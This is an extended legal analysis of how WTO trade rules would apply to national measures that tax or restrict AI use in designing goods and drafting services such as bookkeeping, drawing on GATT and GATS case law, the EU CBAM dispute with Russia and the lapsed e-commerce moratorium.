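The duty to review designs is a regulation. If domestic manufacturers have the same duty, refusing an unreviewed bracket at the port can count as enforcing an internal regulation, which Article III also governs. If they don't, the refusal would be an import ban, which Article XI generally prohibits.

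### A tax on something that isn't in the bracket

Governments discussed taxes like this one more than fifty years ago without settling the matter. Between 1968 and 1970, a working party of 22 GATT members met to decide which domestic taxes a country could also charge on imports and refund on exports. According to its report, GATT's *Border Tax Adjustments* (1970), the members agreed that taxes directly on products, including sales taxes and VAT, qualified and that payroll taxes and social security charges didn't.

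They disagreed about *taxes occultes*, or hidden taxes, which are taxes on the equipment, auxiliary materials and services that firms use to produce or transport other taxable goods. The main examples were taxes on advertising, energy, machinery and transport. Most countries didn't adjust for such taxes at the border, and the working party saw no need to examine the question further because there had been so few complaints about the countries that did. A tax on the tokens used to design a bracket is a tax on a service used in production, so whether it can be adjusted at the border is also unsettled.

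The most helpful precedent is the *US – Superfund* case of 1987. The United States taxed certain chemicals and put a matching tax on imported substances made from them. The panel accepted the import tax because it corresponded to the tax on the chemicals used as materials. It didn't have to rule on taxes on services or anything else that leaves no material in the product.

The American law also set a default for importers who didn't report which chemicals had gone into a substance. They faced a penalty rate of 5% of the substance's value, but the Treasury could instead calculate the tax from the predominant American method of production. The panel let the penalty provision stand because this alternative meant the government might never have to impose the penalty. A default based on the tokens that domestic designers typically use would therefore be easier to defend than a deliberately high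 one.

With design, unlike with chemicals, the correct charge per item depends on how many items the factory eventually makes. If the Vietnamese factory spent €4,000 on tokens and makes 2,000 brackets, the tokens cost €2 per bracket and the charge is 20 cents. If the design sells well and the factory makes 4,000, the charge should have been 10 cents from the start. The 1970 working party accepted average rates for refunds on some goods with many ingredients, so an average might be acceptable here too. But a government must be able to explain its method if another member asks.

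Even if tokens qualify, human-designed brackets are a problem, because the token tax doesn't apply to a home bracket that people designed. If that bracket is "like" the Vietnamese one, the import is taxed 20 cents more than the home product, and Article III:2 allows no excess for like products. The government would reply that AI-designed home brackets are taxed the same 20 cents, and that the panel should compare imports as a group with home products as a group. That reply is sensible, but a panel might not accept it. If the government argues instead that the token tax isn't a tax on brackets, it loses the basis for charging it on imports.

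### Refunds for exporters

A domestic manufacturer that exports brackets will want its token tax back. The WTO's subsidies agreement forbids export subsidies on goods, and it treats some tax refunds as subsidies. A government can't refund a firm's profit or payroll taxes as a reward for exporting, but it can refund an indirect tax, such as VAT, up to the amount it levies on the same goods sold at home.

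Taxes on inputs face a stricter rule if they build up over several stages of production without credit for tax already paid. A government can refund these taxes on exports alone only if making the exported product "consumes" the inputs. The agreement's definition covers inputs physically present in the product, energy, fuels and oil used in production, and catalysts. That includes coal that heats a furnace, but the definition doesn't mention tokens. A government could argue that its token tax applies only once and so comes under the more generous rule for VAT and similar taxes, but no ruling has tested that argument for AI.

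| Home tax | Matching charge on imported brackets | Refund on exported brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax or VAT on brackets | Allowed | Allowed, up to the tax on home sales |
| Tax on tokens used for design | Unsettled since 1970 | Uncertain, because tokens aren't a listed input |
| Payroll tax on designers | Not allowed | Export subsidy |
| Tax on an AI company's profits | Not allowed | Export subsidy |

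If a government refunds the average input tax to every exporter, those that used less AI than average get back more than they paid. Other countries can treat the excess as an export subsidy and impose duties to offset it, so the government needs reliable records of how much AI each exporter used.

### Whether the two brackets are alike

The 1970 working party suggested judging likeness case by case, using a product's end uses, consumers' tastes and habits, and the product's properties, nature and quality. Later rulings added its customs classification. The two brackets are almost certainly alike by these criteria, because they have the same shape and customs code, contain the same steel and carry the same load.

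De Stefano (2026), in *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, reaches the same conclusion about carbon. Cement from a clean kiln and cement from a dirty one are like products, since the emissions occur during production and don't change the cement. The importing country's best hope is evidence that crane makers pay more for brackets with reviewed designs and won't accept unreviewed ones instead, which would mean the two kinds compete less closely. Safety could count too, because in *EC – Asbestos* (2001) the health risk from asbestos fibres was part of the comparison. But if AI-designed brackets are physically weaker, the government could test brackets instead of asking who designed them.

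For years lawyers disputed whether a country could regulate foreign production methods. In 1991 a GATT panel ruled against an American ban on tuna from Mexico, whose fleet killed dolphins while fishing. The panel reasoned that Article III covered only rules about tuna as a product, so a rule about how it was caught was an import ban under Article XI. It also refused to let the United States use GATT's exceptions to protect dolphins outside its own territory. GATT members never adopted the panel's report, so it was not binding, but many people concluded from it that trade law forbade production-method rules.

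The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, moved away from that position in *US – Shrimp* (1998). The United States had banned shrimp from countries that didn't make fishing boats protect sea turtles. The Appellate Body accepted that an exception could cover such a condition on foreign production, but it faulted how the United States had applied the ban. A rule about production methods therefore isn't automatically unlawful, but a government usually has to defend it under an exception.

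To establish a breach of Article III, Vietnam would have to show both that its brackets are like domestic ones and that the review requirement harms the imports' chances of competing. If Vietnamese factories can get a review as easily as domestic factories, the harm may be small. But if only domestic engineers qualify as reviewers, imports will bear most of the burden. In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body held that harm to like imports' competitive opportunities is enough for a breach of Article III. The government's reasons matter only under the exceptions.

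Article I separately requires most-favoured-nation treatment. CBAM exempts goods from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, which belong to the EU's carbon market or have a linked one. De Stefano considers this a breach that the EU will have to justify. A country would face the same problem if it admitted every bracket from places that require AI designs to be reviewed. It would do better to let each factory prove that its design was reviewed, wherever the factory is.

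### Which exceptions could apply

Article XX lists ten grounds on which a government may depart from the rest of GATT, and they don't include protecting jobs or keeping home firms competitive. A government that wants to preserve work for its own designers could try a temporary safeguard under Article XIX, but only if a rise in imports is seriously injuring home producers. Article XX explicitly mentions one production method, prison labour, and has nothing similar for AI.

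A crane that drops its load can kill someone, so the obvious ground for the bracket is paragraph (b), which covers measures "necessary" to protect human life or health. The government would need evidence that unreviewed AI designs fail more often and that a review catches the faults. De Stefano explains that the complaining country then proposes a less restrictive alternative, and the defending country has to show that it isn't reasonably available. Vietnam would probably propose testing the finished bracket under load. The government could answer that a short test misses cracks that develop over five years of use, while an engineer can spot the sharp corner where they will start. Without an answer like that, the condition will probably fail.

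A token charge is much harder to defend on safety grounds, because an importer can pay the 20 cents and still sell a dangerous bracket.

Paragraph (g) covers measures "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, provided the government also restricts production or consumption at home. "Relating to" is an easier standard to meet than necessity. Clean air counted as an exhaustible natural resource in *US – Gasoline* (1996). De Stefano expects the EU to rely on both (b) and (g) for CBAM. A government could invoke (g) for an AI measure that aimed to limit the electricity and water that data centres consume. A charge on electricity or emissions would fit that aim better than one on tokens, because token counts are a poor guide to power use.

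Paragraph (d) allows measures necessary to secure compliance with laws that are consistent with GATT. It could support a penalty for a false certificate that an engineer had reviewed the bracket, if the certificate broke a home law against fraud. But not every import ban enforces a home rule, because a Vietnamese designer who has no duty under that rule isn't breaking it.

Public morals, under paragraph (a), may be the most tempting ground for AI rules. WTO rulings define public morals broadly, as a community's standards of right and wrong. The EU banned most seal products because Europeans objected to cruel methods of killing seals. In *EC – Seal Products*, the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, even though the hunts took place in other countries.

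A government could therefore argue that its public considers it wrong to leave certain decisions to machines. The argument would be credible for a product such as an autonomous weapon, and for some decisions about people. It is weak for a crane bracket, because few people have moral objections to how one is designed. The government would need evidence of public concern, and its domestic law would have to reflect that concern. If domestic factories can continue the practice by paying a 10% tax, a panel may doubt that the country considers it immoral.

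A government that invokes public morals must still explain how its measure protects them. In 2020 a panel rejected the United States' claim that its tariffs on Chinese goods protected public morals against theft and unfair competition, because the United States hadn't shown how tariffs on the particular products it chose served that aim. De Stefano thinks a panel is unlikely to use the public morals exception for CBAM. In two cases about EU limits on biofuel from palm oil, the EU cited moral concerns as well as environmental ones, but the panels relied on the health and conservation exceptions.

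A carbon measure is also easier to defend than an AI measure because carbon dioxide from a Vietnamese steel mill contributes to warming in every country. An importing country therefore has an interest in the emissions even if the steel is perfect. Nearly every government has also joined climate treaties, and De Stefano notes that panels can interpret GATT in light of other international law. An unreviewed design harms people in the importing country only if the bracket fails there, and no comparable treaty identifies unreviewed design as a common problem. In *US – Shrimp*, the Appellate Body pointed out that the turtles also swam in American waters, and left open whether the exceptions have a territorial limit. If a country tried to reduce AI delegation worldwide without pointing to harm at home, its defence would depend on there being no such limit.

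### Arbitrary discrimination

A measure that passes one of these tests must also satisfy the opening clause of Article XX. The clause, as given in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, forbids a government to apply a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or without justification between countries "where the same conditions prevail", or to use it as hidden protectionism. Most of the well-known environmental measures had an acceptable aim but failed under this clause.

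In *US – Gasoline*, American refiners could measure a fuel's cleanliness against their own past performance, while foreign refiners had to use a standard figure. The United States argued that foreign data was difficult to verify. The Appellate Body found that the United States hadn't done enough to seek help from Venezuela and Brazil, the complaining countries. Default values for AI use could raise the same problem. CBAM lets a foreign mill replace the default with its own figure, but for AI use, verifying tokens can cost more than a small charge. If in practice domestic factories pay on real use and foreign ones pay on a default, the measure will look much like the American gasoline rule.

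In the shrimp case, the United States in effect required other countries to copy its own turtle programme, and refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when a boat had used the right nets. It gave some Caribbean countries three years to adapt and others only four months. After losing, it agreed to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness and negotiated seriously with the countries affected. The Appellate Body let the revised ban stand in 2001. For the bracket, this suggests accepting qualified Vietnamese engineers and other methods that find as many design faults, and giving every country the same time to prepare.

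The EU lost the opening-clause argument over seals because of its exception for traditional Inuit hunts. Those hunts could be as cruel as the others, the exception's criteria were vague enough to admit hunts that resembled commercial ones, and the EU had done more to help Inuit in Greenland use the exception than Inuit in Canada. An AI rule that exempted small workshops, or one favoured country's certification scheme, would need an explanation that fits the rule's purpose. A safety rule's exemption for small workshops would be hard to justify, because an unreviewed bracket from a workshop with six employees is as dangerous as one from a large factory.

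The palm-oil cases, brought by Malaysia and Indonesia, are the closest to AI in that they concerned an effect nobody can detect in the product. The EU restricted palm-oil fuel because growing the crop can push farming into forests, and it had to classify crops using data on land use. According to De Stefano, the panels accepted the environmental aim but found that the EU hadn't reviewed its data in time and that its criteria and certification procedure had defects. Data on AI use would go out of date much faster than data on forests. A default token figure from 2024 would be a poor guide to how a factory designs brackets in 2026, so a government would need to commit to regular updates.

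The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade might also apply if the review relates closely enough to the bracket's characteristics. In *US – Tuna II* (2012), Mexico challenged the American rules for "dolphin-safe" labels, which denied the label to tuna caught by chasing dolphins, the method Mexico's fleet used, but didn't demand equal proof that boats elsewhere weren't killing dolphins by other methods. The United States lost, revised its rules twice, and won in 2018 because the requirements now matched the risk in each fishery. A panel would similarly ask why an AI's design needs a review when a junior employee's doesn't. If the employee's unreviewed designs fail just as often, the rule isn't even-handed.

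De Stefano thinks CBAM can probably pass the opening clause overall, because countries without comparable carbon pricing aren't in the same position as those the EU exempts. He is less confident about the rules for calculating emissions. This argument would be harder to make for AI. Carbon prices can be compared as amounts per tonne, but there is no obvious way to decide whether compulsory insurance for manufacturers in one country is comparable to a duty to review designs in another.

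### Russia's case against CBAM

The first WTO dispute over CBAM, DS639, may clarify some of these points. Russia requested consultations in May 2025. It claims that CBAM violates the most-favoured-nation and national treatment rules, the EU's commitments on maximum duties, and the prohibition on import restrictions (Squire Patton Boggs, *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*, 2025). It also cites GATT's transparency rules, the agreement on import licensing, and the terms on which five EU members joined the WTO.

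Many of Russia's objections concern measurement. It argues that the EU imposes its own methods of calculating emissions, uses default values that differ by country of origin, and doesn't properly credit other countries' climate policies. A ruling against the default values would matter a great deal for a charge on embedded AI use, which would depend on defaults even more than CBAM does.

Russia's other main claim is that the EU's free emission allowances are an export subsidy. Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, explains that an industry qualifies as at risk of carbon leakage if an indicator combining its emissions and its trade exceeds 0.2. Exports count as trade, so Russia argues that the allowances depend partly on exporting. The EU can point to a footnote in the *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (SCM Agreement)*, under which a subsidy isn't an export subsidy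 merely because its recipients export. The indicator also counts imports, which further weakens Russia's argument. A government that exempted trade-exposed firms from a token tax could face the same complaint.

The EU refused to hold consultations because of Russia's war against Ukraine. On 24 July 2026, it told the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all WTO members, that it objected to a panel. It described CBAM as a non-discriminatory climate measure that complies with WTO rules. It added that it had suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security interests, and that Russia couldn't rely on WTO rules for better access to the EU market while the war continued.

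A member can block a panel only once, so the Dispute Settlement Body established one on 25 September 2026, after Russia's second request. Thailand and 17 other members reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026). EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026) reports that the EU will argue its case before the panel but won't deal with Russia directly. The next step is to appoint the panellists, but none appear to have been appointed by early December 2026.

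The WTO panel's report on the CBAM could be years away. dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026) mentions several months, but recent cases have taken much longer. According to World Trade Scanner's *EU Loses Case at WTO on Stainless Steel Subsidies by Indonesia* (2025), the WTO established the panel for Indonesia's challenge to EU duties on stainless steel in May 2023, and members received its report in October 2025. At that pace, the CBAM report would arrive in January 2029.

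### What a ruling is worth

A panel report binds the parties once the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. If a party appeals first, adoption has to wait for the Appellate Body. Since 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, because the United States blocks appointments. A group of 130 members has proposed filling the vacancies at least 95 times, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026), but the United States still objects. A losing government can therefore keep a report from becoming binding by appealing it.

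The EU criticises this situation but has also taken advantage of it. In September 2025 it appealed a ruling on its duties on Indonesian biodiesel (Bahamas Trade Info's *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel* (2025)). Two months later it appealed the stainless steel ruling that Indonesia had waited more than two years to get (Bahamas Trade Info's *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case* (2025)). Squire Patton Boggs expects Russia's case to have little practical effect because whichever side loses can appeal.

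Some members have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. It covered 58 members and close to 60% of world trade, according to the EU's statements of 24 October 2025, in which the EU also welcomed Vietnam's decision to join. The EU and China have agreed to use it in their dispute over duties on Chinese electric cars (USTR's *Definitive Countervailing Duties on New Battery Electric Vehicles from China*). Russia, India, Indonesia and the United States don't participate. If the country that restricts the bracket is a member of the MPIA, it could face a binding ruling in a case brought by Vietnam but could leave an identical case brought by India unresolved.

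Governments also accept some rulings without appealing. On 28 August 2026, WTO members adopted a panel report on EU duties on Indonesian fatty acids (Freight News, *WTO members adopt panel report regarding EU duties on fatty acids*, 2026). Nobody appealed the palm-oil reports either, so the EU is legally required to change the palm-oil rules.

It hasn't yet done so, and the deadlines passed in January and February 2026. The Commission adopted amendments on 10 April, but the European Parliament objected on 8 July, so they could not take effect in September as planned. Indonesia had already asked for permission to suspend trade concessions to the EU. The EU sent that request to arbitration with a statement on 19 March, and Indonesia can't retaliate until the arbitration ends.

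## Testing a measure on services against WTO law

When a foreign office drafts accounts with AI and emails them to a client, it supplies a service, so a panel would judge a measure on those accounts under GATS instead of GATT. GATT entitled the crane bracket to national treatment because it was a product, but under GATS imported bookkeeping gets national treatment only if the importing country promised it.

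### What the country promised

GATS divides trade in services into four modes. In mode 1, the service crosses the border, as when an accountant emails accounts to a foreign client. In mode 2, the customer goes abroad. In mode 3, the supplier opens an office in the customer's country, and in mode 4 it sends people there. Each WTO member has a schedule that lists the sectors it has opened, with separate entries for market access and national treatment under each mode. "None" means the country keeps no limits, and "unbound" means it has promised nothing.

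Few GATS duties apply without such a promise. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, names most-favoured-nation treatment and transparency as the main ones. A country that made no promise on cross-border bookkeeping can therefore ban AI-drafted accounts from abroad while its own firms keep producing them, as long as the ban covers all foreign countries.

| Promise for cross-border bookkeeping | Ban on AI drafting, at home and abroad | Duty to check, at home and abroad | Charge on imports only |
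|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| National treatment | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Breach |
| National treatment and market access | Could count as a quota | Probably allowed | Breach |

The table assumes that the measure treats all foreign countries alike, and one of the exceptions in GATS might still excuse a breach.

Whether GATS limits an AI restraint depends largely on the commitments governments negotiated in the 1990s, and very little on how much harm the AI does. The EU made no commitments on audiovisual services, so it could limit AI dubbing in imported films without breaching its market-access or national-treatment obligations. A country that opened its accounting sector to win concessions on farm goods has much less freedom to restrict AI bookkeeping.

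It may be unclear which promise applies. The classification most members used for their schedules lists bookkeeping and data processing separately, and many countries opened data processing completely. If software prepares the accounts and the foreign supplier employs no bookkeepers, it could argue that it sells data processing. A panel would have to choose, because a service can belong to only one sector. It would probably choose bookkeeping, since that is what the client is buying, but a government should read both entries before it drafts a rule.

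Under Article XIII, the rules on most-favoured-nation treatment, market access and national treatment don't apply to services that a government buys for its own use. A ministry can therefore refuse unchecked foreign accounts, whatever its country has committed to in its schedule, unless a separate procurement agreement forbids it.

### A ban as a quota of zero

The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* lists six kinds of limit that Article XVI forbids where a country has promised market access. They include caps on the number of suppliers, total output and the number of people a supplier may employ. A cap can breach Article XVI even if it applies equally to domestic and foreign firms.

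*US – Gambling* is the leading case. Antigua and Barbuda licensed websites that took bets from Americans, and in 2003 it complained that American laws against remote gambling kept those sites out. The United States replied that it had never agreed to open gambling to foreigners. Its schedule listed "other recreational services (except sporting)", and it argued that "sporting" included gambling. In April 2005 the Appellate Body held that the schedule did commit the United States to open gambling, even though the United States hadn't meant it to.

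The schedule contained no limits on cross-border supply. The WTO therefore found that three federal laws prohibiting remote gambling broke Article XVI, because a ban on remote supply is in effect a quota of zero on both suppliers and their output. *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services (DS 285)* (Irwin and Weiler, 2008) highlights this step because the laws looked like ordinary internal regulation.

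The United States then argued that the laws protected public morals and public order, citing money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. The panel accepted those concerns but didn't accept that the ban was "necessary", because the United States hadn't consulted Antigua first. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because talks might have led nowhere, so they weren't an alternative to the ban. A government that restricts AI on moral grounds can likewise argue necessity without first negotiating with every exporting country.

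The defence failed on one point, because the United States couldn't show that its ban applied to domestic and foreign suppliers alike. Another federal law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. A similar problem could easily arise in bookkeeping. Suppose the duty to check covers all accounts, but an older tax law lets domestic software companies file accounts for small businesses automatically. A foreign supplier could point to that law as Antigua pointed to the Horseracing Act.

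The United States had until 3 April 2006 to comply, and in March 2007 a panel found that it hadn't. Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by about $3.4 billion a year. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, the arbitrator set the limit at $21 million a year in December 2007. The limit was far below Antigua's request mainly because the arbitrator assumed the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horses.

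The arbitrator let Antigua retaliate under TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, because barriers to American services would have harmed Antigua more than the United States. WTO members gave final authorisation in January 2013. Antigua doesn't appear to have used it, and USTR still lists the dispute as pending.

In 2007 the United States also began to withdraw gambling from its schedule of commitments. Article XXI allows this once a commitment has been in force for three years. The government must give at least three months' notice and negotiate compensation with the members affected, who can go to arbitration if they aren't satisfied. The United States reached settlements with the EU, Japan and Canada, among others, by opening other services, but it did not settle with Antigua. A country that wants to ban AI-drafted accounts could do the same before it legislates. It would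 have to make other concessions in return, but it would know what they were before it passed the ban.

### Whether a limit on AI is a quota

Under a ban on AI drafting, foreign offices can still supply accounts that people prepare, so it isn't quite a ban on bookkeeping. The ban concerns how an office produces accounts, not how it delivers them, since they arrive by email whether software or a person drafted them. It therefore differs from the American laws, which a supplier might cite because they broke the rule by prohibiting even one means of delivering a service remotely.

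A footnote to Article XVI also helps the government by excluding measures that "limit inputs for the supply of services" from the prohibition on output caps. If AI is an input to bookkeeping, a limit of 1 million tokens per set of accounts looks like such a measure. The argument is weaker where AI is the service itself. A ban on chatbots that give tax advice, for example, would impose a quota of zero on a foreign company that sells nothing else.

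The duty to check is easier to defend because it sets a minimum amount of human work, whereas Article XVI forbids caps on the number of employees. The duty also doesn't limit how many offices can supply checked accounts or how many accounts they can supply.

Who has the duty may also matter. In *US – Gambling*, the panel thought that restrictions on consumers weren't limits on suppliers or their output, and the Appellate Body left the point open. Putting the duty on the home client, which also makes it easier to enforce, might therefore reduce the risk under Article XVI. This wouldn't help with national treatment, because Article XVII covers "all measures affecting the supply of services", including rules for buyers.

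### Whether a person and an AI supply like services

No WTO ruling has decided whether work by a person and work by an AI are "like" services. To judge likeness, panels look at how far two services, and their suppliers, compete. They use the likeness tests for goods where those tests fit services.

Software and human bookkeeping are probably "like" services. The client gets the same balance sheet, sends it to the same tax office, and may not know who drafted it. Psychotherapy is less clear, because many patients want a human listener and wouldn't accept software at a third of the price. The same could be true of an audit if the client is buying the signature of someone personally liable for it.

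If the services are alike, Vietnam or any other complaining country must still show that the measure favours home suppliers. Suppose foreign offices use AI to draft 90% of the accounts they send to the regulating country, while home firms use it for 30% of theirs. A ban on AI drafting would apply the same rule to both but disrupt three times as large a share of the foreign accounts. Under Article XVII, identical treatment can be less favourable if it shifts competition towards home suppliers, so the foreign offices would have a serious case. As with goods, the government's reasons for the ban would count only under the exceptions.

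A duty to check is less likely to breach WTO law if a foreign office can meet it as easily as a home firm can. If the checker must live in the home country or hold its licence, the foreign office has to hire someone there, and the breach is much clearer. Article VII of the GATS lets a country recognise qualifications from particular countries, but it must then give other countries an adequate chance to show that theirs deserve the same.

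Charges are simpler for services than for goods. GATS sets no maximum duties on imports and does not list which taxes a government may adjust at the border. If home bookkeepers pay a 10% token tax, a charge of €1,000 on the €100,000 contract treats the foreign office no worse than them. The unsettled question about taxes on inputs, which complicated the bracket example, hardly arises. High default values for imports would still be a problem, as they would for goods.

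Rebates for exporters also face fewer limits in services than in goods. The WTO's ban on export subsidies covers only goods. Article XV of GATS only requires members to negotiate rules on services subsidies, and they have never agreed on any. A government could refund the €1,000 to a domestic bookkeeper with a foreign client. If it refunded €1,500, other members could request consultations, but they couldn't impose anti-subsidy duties as they can on goods.

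### A list of countries with adequate oversight

A government might admit AI-drafted accounts only from countries that enforce a duty to check them. That raises a most-favoured-nation question, even in a sector where the government has made no WTO commitments. The nearest precedent is *Argentina – Financial Services*, which Panama brought in 2012.

To stop people from hiding money abroad, Argentina classified countries as cooperative or non-cooperative, depending on whether they shared tax information. Panama challenged eight measures that put extra burdens on dealings with non-cooperative countries. One concerned the tax on interest paid to foreign banks. Argentina counted 43% of the interest as profit if the bank was in a cooperative country and all of it if not, then taxed that profit at 35%. The tax on $1,000 of interest was therefore $150.50 for a bank in a cooperative country and $350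 for any other foreign bank. Other measures concerned reinsurance, access to Argentina's capital market and the registration of foreign branches.

In 2015 the panel found that all eight measures broke the most-favoured-nation rule. It presumed that the services were alike because Argentina treated them differently by country. Argentina defended most of the measures as necessary to enforce its tax laws, and the panel largely agreed. But it found the discrimination arbitrary, because Argentina also classed countries as cooperative if they had only begun negotiating an agreement, and those countries sent no more information than the ones it penalised.

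In April 2016, the Appellate Body overturned the finding of a breach. A panel may presume likeness only if origin is the sole reason for the difference in treatment, and here the difference depended on sharing information. The panel should have examined how the services and suppliers actually competed. The Appellate Body didn't examine this itself, so no breach remained and Argentina didn't have to change anything.

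This is only slightly encouraging for a list based on AI oversight. A country left off the list couldn't rely on the presumption, but it could still prove likeness in the ordinary way, by showing that its offices compete with offices in listed countries for the same clients. That should be easy for bookkeeping. The home country's best counter-evidence would be that clients refuse accounts from places without oversight, but clients' switching to a €30 supplier suggests the opposite.

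The country would then need an exception, and the panel's criticism of Argentina shows how to keep one. If the list is meant to identify countries where someone checks accounts, it can't include a friendly country whose government has only promised to pass a law. Argentina also had a reason to judge whole countries, because it needed other governments' help to see its residents' foreign accounts. An AI measure would lack that reason, since a bookkeeping office can hand over its records itself.

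### Rules about quality

The duty to check is mainly a rule about quality, so Article VI, on domestic regulation, is important. In sectors it has opened, a country must administer its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially. It also can't undermine its commitments with licensing rules, qualification requirements or technical standards that are more burdensome than quality requires and that nobody could reasonably have expected when it made those commitments.

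A foreign office could easily show that nobody who wrote a schedule in 1994 expected a rule about AI drafts. The government could answer that qualified accountants were already reviewing junior colleagues' work in 1994, and that the rule merely applies the same standard to AI. The dispute would then depend on whether checking every set is excessive. The duty would be hard to defend if inspecting 5% of sets caught nearly as many errors and cost €2 a set instead of €40.

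Accountancy also has its own rules, but they have never taken effect. In 1998 WTO members agreed that licensing and qualification requirements for accountants should restrict trade no more than necessary. They planned to bring the rules into force at the end of a negotiating round that never finished. About 70 members have since accepted general rules on licensing procedures for services, which require the procedures to be clear and impartial but do not require members to prove that the licensing requirement itself is necessary.

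Article VI has rarely decided a case. Antigua relied on two of its paragraphs against the United States and failed on both.

### Exceptions

Article XIV resembles GATT's list of exceptions and has the same warning against arbitrary discrimination, but it differs in ways that matter for AI. It covers public order as well as public morals, though governments can invoke public order only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Widespread false accounts that endangered the banking system might be such a threat, but ordinary bookkeeping errors wouldn't.

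The paragraph on enforcing other laws, including those on deceptive practices, privacy and safety, is a better ground for bookkeeping. A government could argue that the check enforces its law against false accounts. It would have to show that the law is consistent with GATS and that the check helps to enforce it.

WTO law on services has no exception for conserving natural resources. A government that restricted AI services to save electricity or water would have to argue that it was protecting life or health, which is harder. The exception for taxes covers differences in treatment aimed at collecting direct taxes, such as income taxes. A token tax is not a direct tax, so a government couldn't use this exception to defend a harsher default value for foreigners.

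GATS also has no working equivalent of GATT's temporary safeguards. Article X required members to negotiate one within three years, but they still haven't agreed on it. If cheap AI bookkeeping from abroad ruined the domestic profession within a year, a government could lawfully respond only by withdrawing its commitment and offering compensation, or by finding an exception that fits.

Article XIV bis protects a country's "essential security interests". It applies to services that supply the military, to nuclear materials and to measures taken during war or another international emergency. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a case about goods, a panel held that it could examine for itself whether such an emergency existed. The United States insists that each country decides this alone. A government could plausibly invoke the clause against a foreign AI service that helps run its air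 force's supply system. Commercial rivalry over products such as bookkeeping software is not an emergency in the panel's sense.

### Customs duties on transmissions

Some governments would prefer to avoid these tests and impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. In 1998 WTO members declared that they wouldn't impose such duties, and until recently they kept renewing this moratorium, usually every two years. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, describes the moratorium as soft law because no member could bring a WTO case against another solely for breaking it.

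The moratorium lapsed on 30 March 2026, when a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended without a deal. The United States wanted an extension to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey would accept only two years. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames them for the failure. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* reports that Brazil argued AI and 3D printing were changing trade too fast for a long commitment. The moratorium had lapsed twice before, in 1999 and 2003, but only because the conferences in those years collapsed over other matters.

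Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. That wasn't enough, and a meeting of the WTO's General Council in October also ended without a decision (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). No renewal appears to have followed by early December. Two smaller groups have made commitments of their own:

| Commitment | Who has joined | Position in December 2026 |
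|---|---|---|
| 1998 moratorium | All WTO members | Lapsed on 30 March 2026 |
| Joint statement led by the United States | 24 governments as of July, including Japan, South Korea and the UK | In effect among them since 8 May 2026 |
| Agreement on Electronic Commerce | 66 members, or 67 in later counts, including the EU, China, Japan and the UK | Not yet in force |

The pledge by the 66 members will not take effect immediately. *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), reports that they adopted a pathway to the agreement on 28 March. The agreement's ban on duties will bind only the members that have formally accepted it, and only after 45 have done so. The members are aiming for mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026).

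Its legal status is also in dispute. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, which the group doesn't have. In July, India and Pakistan questioned the interim arrangements, and the United States said this was not a WTO agreement (Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026)). In October, the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to hold the members' acceptances, and the EU defended her (Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026)).

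The American-led statement is already in effect and covers the content of a transmission as well as the signal. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, quotes trade envoys who believe it violates WTO procedure. Jose warns that governments that join may give up flexibility, because the statement has no exceptions like those in ordinary trade agreements.

### Why customs offices can't use their new freedom

A government outside these groups, and without a trade agreement that forbids it, may now put a duty on imported accounts, but its customs officials wouldn't know that the accounts had arrived. They would also need to classify and value them, and decide when they were imported and where they came from. Suppose an office in Morocco drafts the accounts with an American model that runs in Ireland, and a bookkeeper in Tunisia corrects them. If the duty varies by country, the officials have to decide which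 country the accounts came from, and customs law doesn't settle which country that is.

Indonesia went further than any other country when it added software and other digital goods to its customs tariff in 2018, but it set the rate at zero and has since agreed with the United States to remove those entries. The duties that developing countries forgo are small, on average worth less than 1% of government revenue, according to OECD estimates cited in PwC's *WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026).

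In practice, a tax office would have to collect the duty from the client's invoices, as it does with VAT on foreign services. But if it can do that, it could just as easily collect a tax that domestic suppliers also pay.

A border adjustment for AI use would be an internal tax, which the moratorium never covered, so a country that wants one has little to gain from the moratorium's lapse. A 5% customs duty on the €100,000 contract would cost €5,000 however much AI the office used, and a home bookkeeper would pay nothing. An internal token tax of 10% would cost €1,000 on either bookkeeper's work if both used the same AI.

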